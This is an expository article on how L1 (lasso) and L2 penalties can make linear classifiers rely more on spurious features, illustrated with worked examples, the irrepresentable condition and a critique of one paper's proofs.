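# Why L1 regularisation and similar variable selection can increase a classifier's reliance on spurious features

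## Classifiers, spurious features and the L1 penalty

L1 regularisation trains a predictive model to use only some of the available inputs. It adds a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the model's weights. This penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Robert Tibshirani introduced the method for linear regression in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996), and most statisticians still call it the lasso. It appeals to people who have many candidate inputs and want to keep only a few.

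The L1 penalty keeps a few inputs that predict the labels well in the training data, but some of them may not predict the labels in other data. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) argue that L1 regularisation can make a model depend more on an unreliable input than it would without the penalty.

### Cows, camels and grass

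A linear classifier takes a list of numbers describing an example, x₁ to xₚ, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts one of two labels depending on whether the total is positive or negative. Training chooses the weights that minimise the training loss, which is the average error (for instance, the squared difference between total and label) over a set of labelled examples. This approach assumes that future examples come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, as Gregorová (2018) states in *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities*.

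Photographs of cows show how the assumption fails. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found that recognition systems recognised cows in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment in which most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A network can then reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, reduced the problem to two inputs, the shape of the animal's back and the colour of the background.

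In an invented example of the two-input version, half the photographs show cows (label +1) and half show camels (label −1). The background is grass (+1) or sand (−1) and matches the animal in 95% of photographs. The back looks flat (+1) or humped (−1), but because of bad angles and cropping, this matches the animal in only 85%. The two kinds of mismatch occur independently. Least-squares training then puts a weight of 0.76 on the background and 0.22 on the shape. Both inputs are always +1 or −1, so the input with the larger weight determines the predicted label. The classifier therefore labels every animal on grass a cow, and its overall accuracy is 95%.

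A spurious feature is an input that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label can change when the classifier is used. Hong and colleagues call this a shortcut. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few causal definitions in the machine-learning papers they reviewed. Researchers in the field instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm. Bell and Wang give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet one dependably predicts the other, so the correlation is spurious under the statisticians' definition but not under the one at the start of this paragraph.

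A causal feature is an input that helps to bring about the label. A core feature is an input whose relation to the label stays the same across the settings of interest. People often run the two together, and the cow shows why they shouldn't. A flat back does not make an animal a cow; being a cow gives it a flat back. Shape is an effect of the label, but it is the part of the picture that stays put while pastures and deserts come and go, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out. The benchmark *Spawrious* (2023) allows for this by counting a feature as non-causal only if it neither causes the class nor results from it. (If the label is whatever an annotator typed after looking at the photograph, then the shape did help to cause it. The direction of causation depends on what one takes the label to be. The stability does not.)

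An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a website. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. Fan and colleagues imagine using the classifier above on a farm that keeps both animals. Because the background there never varies, the classifier would give every animal the same label.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so researchers divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called the worst-group accuracy. The cow classifier scores 95% on average and zero on cows photographed on sand. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the matching quantity for training, which is the largest average loss in any group. A common test is Waterbirds, a set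 of 4,795 images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached only 60% accuracy on the minority group. Small groups also make the measure sensitive to labelling mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) traces an odd worst-group result on Waterbirds to three species of land bird mislabelled as "waterbird".

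### How the L1 penalty sets weights to zero

Write L(w) for the training loss. The two common forms of penalised training are:

L1 (lasso): minimise L(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

L2 (ridge): minimise L(w) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)

The penalty strength λ sets how much keeping the weights small matters relative to fitting the data. At zero there is no penalty. Analysts normally standardise the inputs first, giving each a mean of zero and a variance of one, because the penalty otherwise depends on the inputs' units. In the linear cow-and-camel problem of *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the animal inputs have a hundredth of the scale of the background inputs, so a classifier that uses only the animal inputs needs large weights, which the penalty would count heavily against.

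The L1 and L2 penalties affect small weights differently. Under L2, the pull towards zero is 2λw, which fades as the weight w shrinks, so the weight keeps getting smaller without reaching zero. Under L1, the pull is λ whatever the size of the weight. A weight therefore moves away from zero only if the first small step reduces the training loss at a rate greater than λ.

For uncorrelated, standardised inputs and a loss of half the mean squared error, the solutions have a simple form, which Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, sets side by side. If b is the weight without a penalty, then:

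L1: move b towards zero by λ, and stop at zero

L2: divide b by 1 + 2λ

If the unpenalised weights are 3, 1 and 0.4 and λ is 0.5, L1 changes them to 2.5, 0.5 and 0, while L2 changes them to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

Robert Tibshirani explained the same fact geometrically in his original paper. One can replace the penalty with a limit on the total size of the weights. With two weights, the L1 limit allows a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and the L2 limit allows a disc. Curves of equal training loss form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the penalised solution is the point where the expanding ellipses first touch the allowed region. They often touch the diamond at a corner, where one weight is zero, but the disc has no corners, so they rarely touch it where a weight is exactly zero.

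The selected set consists of the features with nonzero weights after training. It is empty when λ is high enough. As λ falls, the feature most strongly correlated with the label in the training data enters first. In the cow example, with half the mean squared error as the loss, the background enters at λ = 0.9 and the shape at λ = 0.36, so between those values the lasso selects only the background. The set usually keeps growing as λ falls, but when several inputs are correlated, a feature can enter and later drop out. In Robert Tibshirani's example of men with prostate cancer, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements when the penalty was chosen automatically.

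Other selection methods also depend on the training data. Filter methods rank features by their statistical association with the label before any model is trained. Stepwise selection adds or removes features one at a time according to how well the resulting model predicts. Both score features by how well they predict the label in the training data, or in held-out data of the same kind.

### Three aims of selection

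People select features for at least three reasons: to predict new data of the same kind as the training data, to find causes, or to stay accurate when the data shift. In the cow photographs, each goal leads to a different choice. The background is the best single input for classifying more photographs from the same website. Neither input helps to find what makes an animal a cow, because the background is only scenery and the shape is an effect of being a cow. The shape is the input to keep for staying accurate on beaches and in barns.

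The second and third aims can coincide, as in a setting that Fan and colleagues describe. In that setting, the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, and the environments differ through interventions on other variables. The weights on the causes are then also the linear weights that perform best under the worst shift of this kind. Data from a single environment are generally not enough to identify these weights because of endogeneity, which is a correlation between an input and the part of the outcome that the true causes don't explain.

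Cross-validation, the usual way to choose λ, serves only the first aim. In the fivefold version, the analyst splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The analyst then chooses the λ with the lowest average error. But all five parts come from the same source. Fan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 pictures from the internet, with 70% used for training and 30% for testing. The background colour improves accuracy on both portions, so the test does not reveal that the feature is spurious. More pictures from the same source would not help. A second data set might, if 60% of the camels stood on sand in one and 90% in the other, because the link between background and animal would change while the link between shape and animal stayed the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses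 that invariant risk minimisation, a training method that compares environments, needs this kind of variation to work.

Cross-validation can also favour a penalty strength λ that increases reliance on spurious features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with an L2 penalty, where the label depends only on core features and the spurious features correlate with the core ones. Assuming Gaussian data, uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance and many more examples than inputs, they proved that the λ with the lowest error on training-like data lies in a range where dependence on the spurious features is still rising with λ. This happens because spurious features help prediction on such data, just as a blue background is useful evidence for a boat when boats in the test pictures also tend to have blue backgrounds. The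 theorem covers only L2. For L1-based selection, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar but looser argument in *Adversarial LassoNet*, that such methods mainly optimise accuracy on the training distribution and may select features that are unstable under shift.

### What counts as amplification

Reliance is how much a classifier's output changes when the spurious feature alone changes. In a linear model, it is the weight on the standardised feature. In other models, one can measure it by experiment. The Stanford AI Lab describes a small neural network that predicted from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with an extra input recording whether the person wore earrings. The network was 82% accurate. Swapping the earrings input without changing the photograph reduced its accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

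That experiment did not use an L1 penalty. Classifiers rely on spurious features even without one, so finding such a feature in a lasso's selected set does not show that the lasso caused the reliance. The penalty amplifies reliance only if the model relies more on spurious features than the same model trained without the penalty. Some comparisons use an L2-penalised model as the baseline instead, which can change the conclusion, so any claim of amplification has to name its baseline. The cow example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The table gives the weights for the original data and for a second version in which the shape is always readable.

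| Training | Shape readable in 85% of photographs | Shape always readable |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | background 0.76, shape 0.22 | background 0, shape 1 |
| L1, λ = 0.36 | background 0.54, shape 0 | background 0, shape 0.64 |
| L2, λ = 0.18 | background 0.54, shape 0.27 | background 0.31, shape 0.53 |

In the first version, the lasso selects the spurious feature and drops the core one. Reliance on the background falls from 0.76 to 0.54, but the background's share of the total weight rises from about 78% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy does not change, because all three classifiers always predict according to the background. A researcher could therefore report a decrease, an increase or no change from the same model, depending on which measure they used.

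In the second version, L1 leaves the background weight at zero and L2 raises it to 0.31. Bombari and Mondelli prove a general form of the L2 result. When the core features determine the label apart from random noise, and there are enough examples, unpenalised linear regression has zero expected reliance on the spurious features, and adding an L2 penalty creates some. Hong and colleagues claim instead that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut. Their proof shows that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of the weights, but this does not imply that each weight shrinks. Robert Tibshirani had already noted in 1996 that a ridge (L2) weight can rise as the penalty increases if the inputs are correlated. An L2-penalised model is therefore a poor substitute for an unpenalised one.

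Training without a penalty can still favour small weights when a model has more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and in linear models gradient descent from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squares, much as if there were an L2 penalty. The Stanford AI Lab gives an example with a single training case. A model restricted to core features needs a weight of 2 on one of them, for a sum of squares of 4. A model that also uses a spurious feature needs two weights of 1, for a sum of squares of 2, so the smallest solution includes the spurious feature. The sum of absolute weights is 2 either way, so an L1 penalty would not favour either solution. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related result, that very wide random-features models (a simplified kind of neural network) with λ at zero behave like linear regression with an L2 penalty above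 zero.

The lasso did not increase reliance in either column of the table, and with two inputs it cannot, provided they are not exact copies of each other. Robert Tibshirani's formula for two inputs shows that both weights shrink by equal amounts until one reaches zero, however strongly the inputs correlate. This guarantee does not hold for three or more inputs. The sum of the absolute weights still has to fall, but as Ryan Tibshirani notes, a single lasso weight can be larger than the least-squares weight on the same selected set. Correlation between the inputs makes this possible. It also makes the lasso's choice among near-duplicates close to arbitrary, as *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) observes.

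## Theory: when one spurious feature costs less than several causes

With three or more inputs, the lasso can raise the weight on a spurious feature. The L1 penalty grows with the total absolute weight, and a model that uses one feature correlated with several causes may need less weight than a model that uses each cause separately. This can happen even if the feature adds no information beyond the causes.

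A ward code in a hospital record could be such a feature. Staff choose a ward after weighing several symptoms, so the code partly summarises those symptoms. Another hospital may assign wards by different criteria.

### Four causes and their summary

Suppose a score Y is half the sum of four independent causes, each with variance 1, and the class is the sign of Y. The training data also contain a spurious feature S, with variance 1, which has a correlation of 0.8 with Y and 0.4 with each cause. All variables are Gaussian, and there are so many examples that sampling error is negligible. The model fits Y, with half the mean squared error as its loss. Without a penalty, it learns the correct weights, which are 0.5 on each cause and 0 on S.

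With an L1 penalty, giving S a small weight s lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty. S carries 0.4 of each cause, so each of the four cause weights can fall by 0.4s without changing how the output depends on the causes. The total absolute weight then falls by 1.6s − s = 0.6s, which lowers the penalty by 0.6λs. S also contains variation unrelated to the causes, with variance 0.36, which adds 0.18s² to the loss. For small s, the penalty falls by more than the loss rises, and their sum is lowest at s = 0.6λ/0.36, or about 1.67λ.

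The weight on S starts at zero and rises with the penalty, while each cause's weight starts at 0.5 and falls at the same rate. At λ = 0.3, S has a weight of 0.5 and every cause has a weight of zero. As λ increases further, the weight on S falls, but S remains the only selected feature until λ reaches 0.8, when the model has no features left.

The table compares these models with L2-penalised ones. The last column gives the accuracy after a shift that makes S independent of Y, as a reorganisation of the wards might.

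| Training | Weight on S | Weight on each cause | Accuracy on training-like data | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 98% | 97% |
| L1, λ = 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 93% | 85% |
| L1, λ = 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 85% | 62% |
| L1, λ from 0.3 to just under 0.8 | 0.50, falling to 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| L2, λ = 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 93% | 85% |
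| L2, λ very large | near 0 | near 0 | 91% | 79% |

The L2 penalty also makes the classifier rely on S when it otherwise would not. The weight on S peaks at 0.25 when λ = 0.3, and the resulting model is identical to the lasso model at λ = 0.15 (λ values are not comparable between L1 and L2). The two methods differ under heavier penalties. A linear classifier's decisions depend only on the ratios between its weights, and under L2 the ratio of the weight on S to the weight on a cause never exceeds 1.6, the ratio of their correlations with Y. The classifier therefore keeps about 79% accuracy after the shift, however strong the L2 penalty is. Under L1 the ratio has no limit, and accuracy can fall to chance.

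As in the cow example, the spurious feature's weight alone is a misleading measure of reliance. Under L2, the weight shrinks again once λ passes 0.3, but its share of the total keeps growing. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance by the covariance between the true label and the model's output after they replace the core feature with an unrelated one. This measure also falls towards zero under a very strong L2 penalty, simply because the whole output becomes small.

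The example also works when the model fits a class instead of a score. Fitting the labels +1 and −1 with the same squared loss multiplies every weight and every threshold by about 0.8, so S is the only feature with a nonzero weight from λ = 0.24 to λ = 0.64.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens in general. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of some of the inputs plus noise. Call those inputs relevant and the rest irrelevant. (Relevant here means only that the input has a nonzero weight in the true linear model, so it need not be a cause.) To test an irrelevant feature, regress it on all the relevant ones together. Give each coefficient a plus sign if the relevant feature's true weight is positive and a minus sign if it is negative, then add them up. The irrepresentable condition holds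 if the absolute value of this sum is below 1 for every irrelevant feature. In matrix form it reads

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where C₁₁ holds the covariances among the relevant features, C₂₁ holds those between irrelevant and relevant features, and β₁ holds the true weights.

The sum is the exchange rate from the example, the amount of weight on the relevant features that one unit of weight on the irrelevant feature can replace. For S it is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the condition fails. The lasso selects a feature that summarises several causes. Zhao and Yu explain that the lasso shrinks the weights of the relevant features too heavily, and an irrelevant feature that correlates with them compensates.

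They proved the condition almost necessary and sufficient. If it holds with some margin, and λ shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the right features with the right signs approaches 1. If it fails, that probability stays away from 1, even if someone who knows the right answer picks the best λ for each data set. This second result assumes a fixed number of features. When the number grows with the data, they proved only that the condition is sufficient.

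Their small simulation shows both outcomes. They drew 1,000 examples with two independent relevant features and a third built as 2/3 of the first plus 2/3 of the second plus a little noise. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the two coefficients of 2/3 added up to 4/3, and the lasso picked the third feature first and never dropped it. When the true weights were −2 and 3, the coefficients cancelled, the condition held, and a suitable λ excluded the third feature. A summary feature lowers the L1 penalty only if it combines the causes in the directions in which they act on the outcome.

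Suppose q independent causes of equal strength together determine the score. A spurious feature that has correlation r with the score, and is equally correlated with each cause, fails the condition when r√q is at least 1. A correlation of 0.8 is enough with two causes, 0.5 with five and 0.3 with twelve. Each cause has correlation 1/√q with the score, so the condition fails exactly when the spurious feature predicts the score at least as well as any single cause. The more causes the signal is spread over, the weaker a spurious feature can be and still be selected.

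Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds even for highly correlated features if every pair has the same positive correlation and that correlation is bounded away from 1. It can fail when an irrelevant feature is more strongly correlated with the relevant features than they are with one another. Zhao and Yu also show that the condition always holds when the correlations are below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant features. This limit is 0.14 for four relevant features and 0.05 for ten.

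Few real data sets with many causes would meet that limit. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) examines 102 characteristics of firms. Across the 5,151 pairs, the average correlation is 0.008, and 90% of the correlations lie between −0.16 and 0.19. It warns that even these small values do not show that the condition holds, because the condition depends on the correlations taken together. For example, if a feature correlates 0.19 with each of six independent causes, all acting in the same direction, the correlations sum to 1.14.

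To see how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for each combination of total and relevant features. All the matrices satisfied it with eight features, one of them relevant. That fell to 19.5% with 256 features, 32 of them relevant, and to 1.3% with 32 features, half of them relevant. Random matrices are only a rough guide to real inputs, because real inputs tend to fall into blocks and the condition then needs to hold only within each block. Still, the results suggest that the condition can't be assumed when more than a handful of features are relevant.

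Classifiers with other losses have their own versions of the condition. For L1-penalised logistic regression, *Tuning parameter calibration for ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2016) replaces the plain covariances with weighted ones, in which examples near the decision boundary count most. *Asymptotic distribution and sparsistency for l1-penalized parametric M-estimators* (2009) does the same for the linear support vector machine, which tries to separate the two classes by a margin. Its covariances use only the examples lying exactly on the edges of the margin. A spurious feature may therefore pass or fail the condition depending on how it relates to the causes in the hard cases, regardless of how it relates to them in the easy ones.

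#### Stable but wrong

Stability selection, which repeats the selection on random halves of the data and checks how often each feature is chosen, fails against a summary feature because resampling changes the examples but leaves the correlations between features as they were. *2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) simulated 100 examples with 1,000 features, of which five were relevant. Ten of the irrelevant features were made to violate the condition slightly, with a sum of 1.15. The lasso selected these ten in 47% of the half-samples on average, against 56% for the four weaker relevant features. These frequencies are too close for any threshold to separate the two groups reliably.

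Their remedy is to add random noise to the inputs before each fit, which on average has the same effect as adding an L2 penalty to the lasso. At a moderate noise level, the ten irrelevant features dropped to 9% or less. But they also show a case where the relevant features correlate with each other and the noise makes the violation worse.

Adding an L2 penalty would not help in the four-cause example either. For uncorrelated relevant features, Nouraie and colleagues prove that the added L2 term replaces the irrepresentable sum with a weighted average of the original sum and 1/λ times the irrelevant feature's covariance with the outcome. For S, these two values are 1.6 and 0.8/λ. Both exceed 1 whenever λ is below 0.8, so no mixture of the two penalties removes S from a model that contains any features. The L2 term helps remove features that correlate with the relevant inputs but only weakly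 with the outcome. A spurious feature that a classifier is likely to use correlates strongly with the outcome, so the L2 term is unlikely to remove it.

### When the penalty is large enough to matter

When the condition fails, the lasso keeps S in the selected set but may give it very little weight. At λ = 0.01, S has a weight of 0.017, compared with 0.48 for each cause. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026), a review, gives separate conditions for selecting the right features and for estimating their weights accurately, and the conditions for accurate weights are weaker. As the amount of data grows and λ shrinks, the lasso's weights can converge to the true weights even while it still selects the wrong features.

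With ample data, selecting λ by cross-validated accuracy would give a small λ in this example, and the model would rely only slightly on S. On cases like those in the training data, the S-only model is right 80% of the time, the L2 model at its peak 93%, and a lightly penalised lasso at least 98%.

Scarce data change this, because λ must then be large enough to keep out features that correlate with the outcome by luck. In their simulation, Nouraie and colleagues set λ to the square root of log p divided by n, where p is the number of features and n the number of examples. With 1,000 features and half-samples of 50, that comes to 0.37. In the four-cause example, a λ of 0.37 would leave S as the only selected feature. If the four causes and S sat among 1,000 candidates and the analyst followed this rule, S would be alone for any n below about 77. At 1,000 examples its weight would be 0.14 and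 the accuracy after the shift about 94%, and at 10,000 examples 0.04 and about 98%. (These figures ignore sampling error, which would make the small-sample cases messier.)

A limit on the number of features has a similar effect, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Such limits are common where collecting each input takes time or money. *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection* (Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of a 26-item mental health survey that clinics usually shorten to nine or two questions. If the four-cause model may use only one input, S is the best predictor on data like the training data. It explains 64% of the variance in the score, while a single cause explains 25%. With two inputs, S and one cause explain 68%, while two causes explain 50%. With three inputs, three causes explain 75%, and S with two causes explains 74%. If the limit is one or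 two inputs, an exhaustive search for the best predictors would therefore select S, so the limit itself causes part of the problem, which would arise with any good selection method.

Because the four causes are interchangeable in this example, the lasso adds them all at once when λ falls below 0.3, and the selected set jumps from S alone to all five features. An analyst limited to four features would therefore get only S, even though the four causes together would classify every case correctly. No value of λ makes the lasso select the causes without S.

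Other procedures avoid this problem when data are plentiful. Zhao and Yu point out that one can fit the model without a penalty and discard the features with small weights, which would remove S. The adaptive lasso uses a first round of estimates to penalise unpromising features more heavily, and *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) notes that this method can work without the irrepresentable condition. Both procedures need a reliable first estimate. But people most often use the lasso when there are more features than examples, and the unpenalised fit is then not unique.

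### One cause and a close substitute

Now let Y equal a single cause U, and let S have a correlation of 0.9 with U. This is a stronger correlation than S had with any variable in the four-cause example, yet the lasso gives S a weight of zero at every λ. One unit of weight on S replaces only 0.9 units on U, so moving weight from U to S never lowers the lasso's objective. Zhao and Yu prove more generally that the condition always holds when only one feature is relevant and no irrelevant feature, once standardised, is almost perfectly correlated with it.

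At λ = 0.25, the L2 penalty instead puts a weight of 0.31 on S and 0.48 on U. Squaring makes the penalty on a small weight very small, so moving some of the weight from U to S lowers the total penalty. If S then becomes independent of U, the L2 classifier's accuracy falls to about 82%, while the lasso classifier's stays at 100%. U corresponds to the cow's shape in the example where the shape was readable in every photograph.

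The protection depends on measuring U accurately. In the other version of the cow example, the recorded shape was sometimes wrong, so the lasso kept the background as a feature because it carried information that the recorded shape lacked.

The number of causes that a spurious feature stands in for matters as much as the strength of its correlation with the label. In the four-cause example, S correlates less strongly with the score, but the L1 penalty still selects it. A feature that closely tracks a single cause is selected only if using it incurs a smaller L1 penalty than using that cause. This never happens when all inputs are standardised, but it can when their scales differ.

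### Hong and colleagues' two propositions

Hong and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict the one-cause example. Their first proposition is that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut, whereas an L1 penalty can move all of the weight onto it. Their second gives conditions under which a penalty removes the shortcut. However, neither proof quite supports the warning about L1.

For the L1 half of the first proposition, they use a counterexample where the causal feature U and the shortcut S are exact copies, so the model's output depends only on the sum of their two weights. Without a penalty, any split of that sum fits equally well, and they take an even split as the usual choice. They observe that with an L1 penalty, the whole weight may go to S.

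The weight may go to S, but it may equally go to U. If neither weight is negative, the L1 penalty depends only on their sum, so it reduces the total without affecting how the total is divided. The division depends on the software. An algorithm that starts from zero and updates one weight at a time gives all the weight to whichever column it reaches first. Compared with the even split, the weight on S might almost double or vanish, depending on the order of the columns. This is a good reason to distrust the lasso's choice between duplicates, but it is not evidence that the L1 penalty favours shortcuts.

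The L2 half fails because a penalty can shrink combinations of the weights without shrinking each weight. In the one-cause example, the combinations are the sum of the weights on U and S and the difference between them. Without a penalty, U has a weight of 1 and S has 0, so the sum and the difference are both 1. At λ = 0.25, the sum shrinks to 0.79 and the difference to 0.17. The difference shrinks much more because U and S rarely disagree in the data, so shrinking it raises the loss only slightly. The weight on the shortcut S is half of 0.79 − 0.17, so it rises from 0 to 0.31 even though both combinations shrink.

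An L2 penalty can have the same effect in neural networks. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026), the tighter a digit-recognition network's L2 constraint was, the more it relied on a planted shortcut, and its accuracy fell well below chance when the shortcut was reversed.

The second proposition is more nearly correct. Here the shortcut is a combination of two causal features, C and U, with coefficients δc and δu. The condition for L1 to remove the shortcut is that δc + δu is at most 1. This is the irrepresentable condition for two causes with positive weights, apart from the borderline case of exactly 1. However, the proof penalises C, although the set-up leaves it out of the penalty. If C were unpenalised, replacing weight on C would not reduce the penalty, so it would be enough for δu to be below 1.

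If S is an exact combination of two independent causes, C and U, standardising the features makes the two coefficients sum to more than 1, which breaks the condition. Hong and colleagues suggest that standardising secures the condition because it makes the coefficients sum to 1. But when all three variables have a variance of 1, it is the squares of the coefficients that sum to 1, so two positive coefficients must sum to more than 1. Coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, sum to 1.4. Correlation between the causes lowers the sum, but it reaches 1 only when they are perfectly correlated. Noise in S can bring the sum below 1, but that noise has to be in the data already, because rescaling can't add it.

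Their warning about L1 therefore still holds, but for different reasons from the ones they give. The penalty can favour a shortcut that summarises two or more causes, but not one that duplicates a single cause. The second proposition, with the standardising claim removed, describes when this happens. Their experiments provide evidence that does not depend on these proofs.

### Chance among near-copies

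The one-cause result assumed unlimited data. In a finite sample, a spurious feature S that nearly copies the cause U can by chance correlate more strongly with the outcome than U does, and the lasso then picks S first. Suppose that S correlates 0.99 with U and that the outcome is U plus an equal amount of noise. Then this happens in roughly one in four samples of 100 examples, and in a little over one in a hundred samples of 1,000. The penalty does not favour S here, and on average U correlates more strongly with the outcome. But a classifier is trained on a single sample, and whoever trains it cannot tell from that sample whether the lasso picked the cause or the near-copy first.

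An L2 penalty would split the weight about evenly in either kind of sample, so the reliance on S would be moderate and predictable. The lasso puts either nearly all the weight on S or none, depending on the sample.

Selection can also go wrong by dropping features that only look redundant. *Accept-Reject Lasso* distinguishes interchangeable features from those that are correlated only because of how the data was collected, for example by pooling patients from two very different hospitals. It is sensible to keep just one of a set of interchangeable features. But when the correlation comes from data collection, the dropped features carry information of their own, which the classifier will lack when the correlation disappears.

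The paper simulated 1,000 features, 300 of them informative. These included ten groups of ten interchangeable features and ten groups of ten that correlated only because of a shift affecting some of the examples. The target was to select one feature from each interchangeable group and every other informative feature. With 1,000 examples and a signal three times as strong as the noise, a cross-validated lasso selected about 96 features. It found 26% of the target features, and 58% of its choices were correct. The elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty, found 98% of the target features but kept 959 of the 1,000, so about four in five of its choices were wrong. The adaptive lasso found 33%, and 35% of its choices were correct.

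Even with stability selection, the lasso did poorly here, finding 14%. If the lasso picks a different member of a correlated group in each resample, no member appears often enough to pass the threshold, and the method may discard the whole group. Selection frequency can therefore be a misleading sign of trustworthiness, because a core feature with several near-copies can look unstable and drop out, while a spurious feature that sums up several causes is selected in sample after sample.

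## Theory: why easily learned features are cheap to keep

The spurious feature in the four-cause example added little to the L1 penalty because it stood in for several causes. Research on neural networks usually explains shortcuts differently, by arguing that networks rely on the features that are easiest to learn. In that research, "easy" mostly means that a feature starts to affect the output early in training. The L1 penalty depends only on the size of the weights, however long they took to learn, so it favours an easy feature only if that feature needs less weight.

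Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature easy to learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions, including how few straight pieces the decision boundary needs, how few parameters a model needs, and how well a linear model can read the feature off an untrained network. Paren expects the definitions to agree closely outside specially constructed cases. For a penalty on weights, however, it helps to separate three properties a feature can have: a large numerical scale, a simple linear link to the label, and information concentrated in few dimensions.

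### Large scale

Suppose an input takes the values +A and −A. Moving the classifier's score by m requires a weight of m/A, which adds an L1 penalty of λm/A. The penalty for an input with A = 5 is therefore a fifth of the penalty for one with A = 1. Under L2 the penalty is λm²/A², so the ratio is one twenty-fifth.

Scale also affects which input the lasso selects first. With labels of +1 and −1 and half the mean squared error as the loss, the lasso first selects the input with the largest covariance with the label, which is the input's scale A times its correlation with the label. An input with A = 5 and a correlation of 0.3 has a covariance of 1.5, so the lasso selects it before an input with A = 1 and a correlation of 0.9, which has a covariance of 0.9.

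The same product determines how fast a linear model learns each feature at the start of training, because gradient descent from zero first changes each weight at a rate equal to this covariance. The feature that the model learns fastest at this stage is therefore also the first that the lasso selects. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves similarly that, early in training, a simplified network learns the spurious feature faster if that feature's strength times its correlation exceeds the strength of the core feature.

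In the one-cause example, where S has a correlation of 0.9 with the cause U, the scale of S determines whether the lasso selects it. The lasso never selects S when both inputs are standardised. Multiplying S by 5 adds no information, but one unit of weight on S now replaces 4.5 units on U, and at λ = 0.25 the lasso selects S alone. Any multiple above 1.11 is enough for the lasso to select S. Without a penalty, the weight on S would be zero at every scale, so the penalty causes all of the reliance on S.

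Neural networks can be sensitive to a feature's scale even without an L1 penalty. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment with digit images that contained a spurious pixel. When the pixel was dim, a network trained with ordinary gradient descent did better than one trained with Muon, a newer algorithm, because it relied mostly on the digit. But the gradient descent network relied mostly on the pixel when it was bright, and did worse than the Muon network.

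### A simple linear link to the label

Suppose two core inputs are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and the label is their product. Together they determine the label, but neither correlates with it on its own. A spurious feature matches the label in 80% of examples, with the mismatches occurring at random. A linear classifier then gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.6 and each core input a weight of zero.

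The classifier relies on the spurious feature even without a penalty, because its inputs don't include the core information in a form it can use. The L1 penalty doesn't amplify this reliance, since it only lowers the spurious feature's weight from 0.6 to 0.6 − λ. If the analyst adds the product of the two core inputs as another input, the label has a single, perfectly measured predictor, and the lasso excludes the spurious feature at every λ.

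Neural networks can construct such products themselves, some more easily than others. Paren used labels that depended on whether an odd number of certain bits were on, and made the task harder by lengthening the string of bits. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, handled noisy labels better but did poorly on long strings even with a lot of data. Simpler multilayer networks improved steadily with more data. The comparison isn't exact, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, but it suggests that how easily a network can construct a feature depends on the network as well as the feature.

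### Information in few dimensions

Spreading a signal over several inputs affects the two penalties differently. The table gives the size of the weights needed to raise the score by one when the signal rises by one standard deviation.

| How the inputs carry the signal | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| One input, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One input, standard deviation 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
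| 25 identical inputs, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 25 independent inputs, each carrying an equal part | 5 | 1 |

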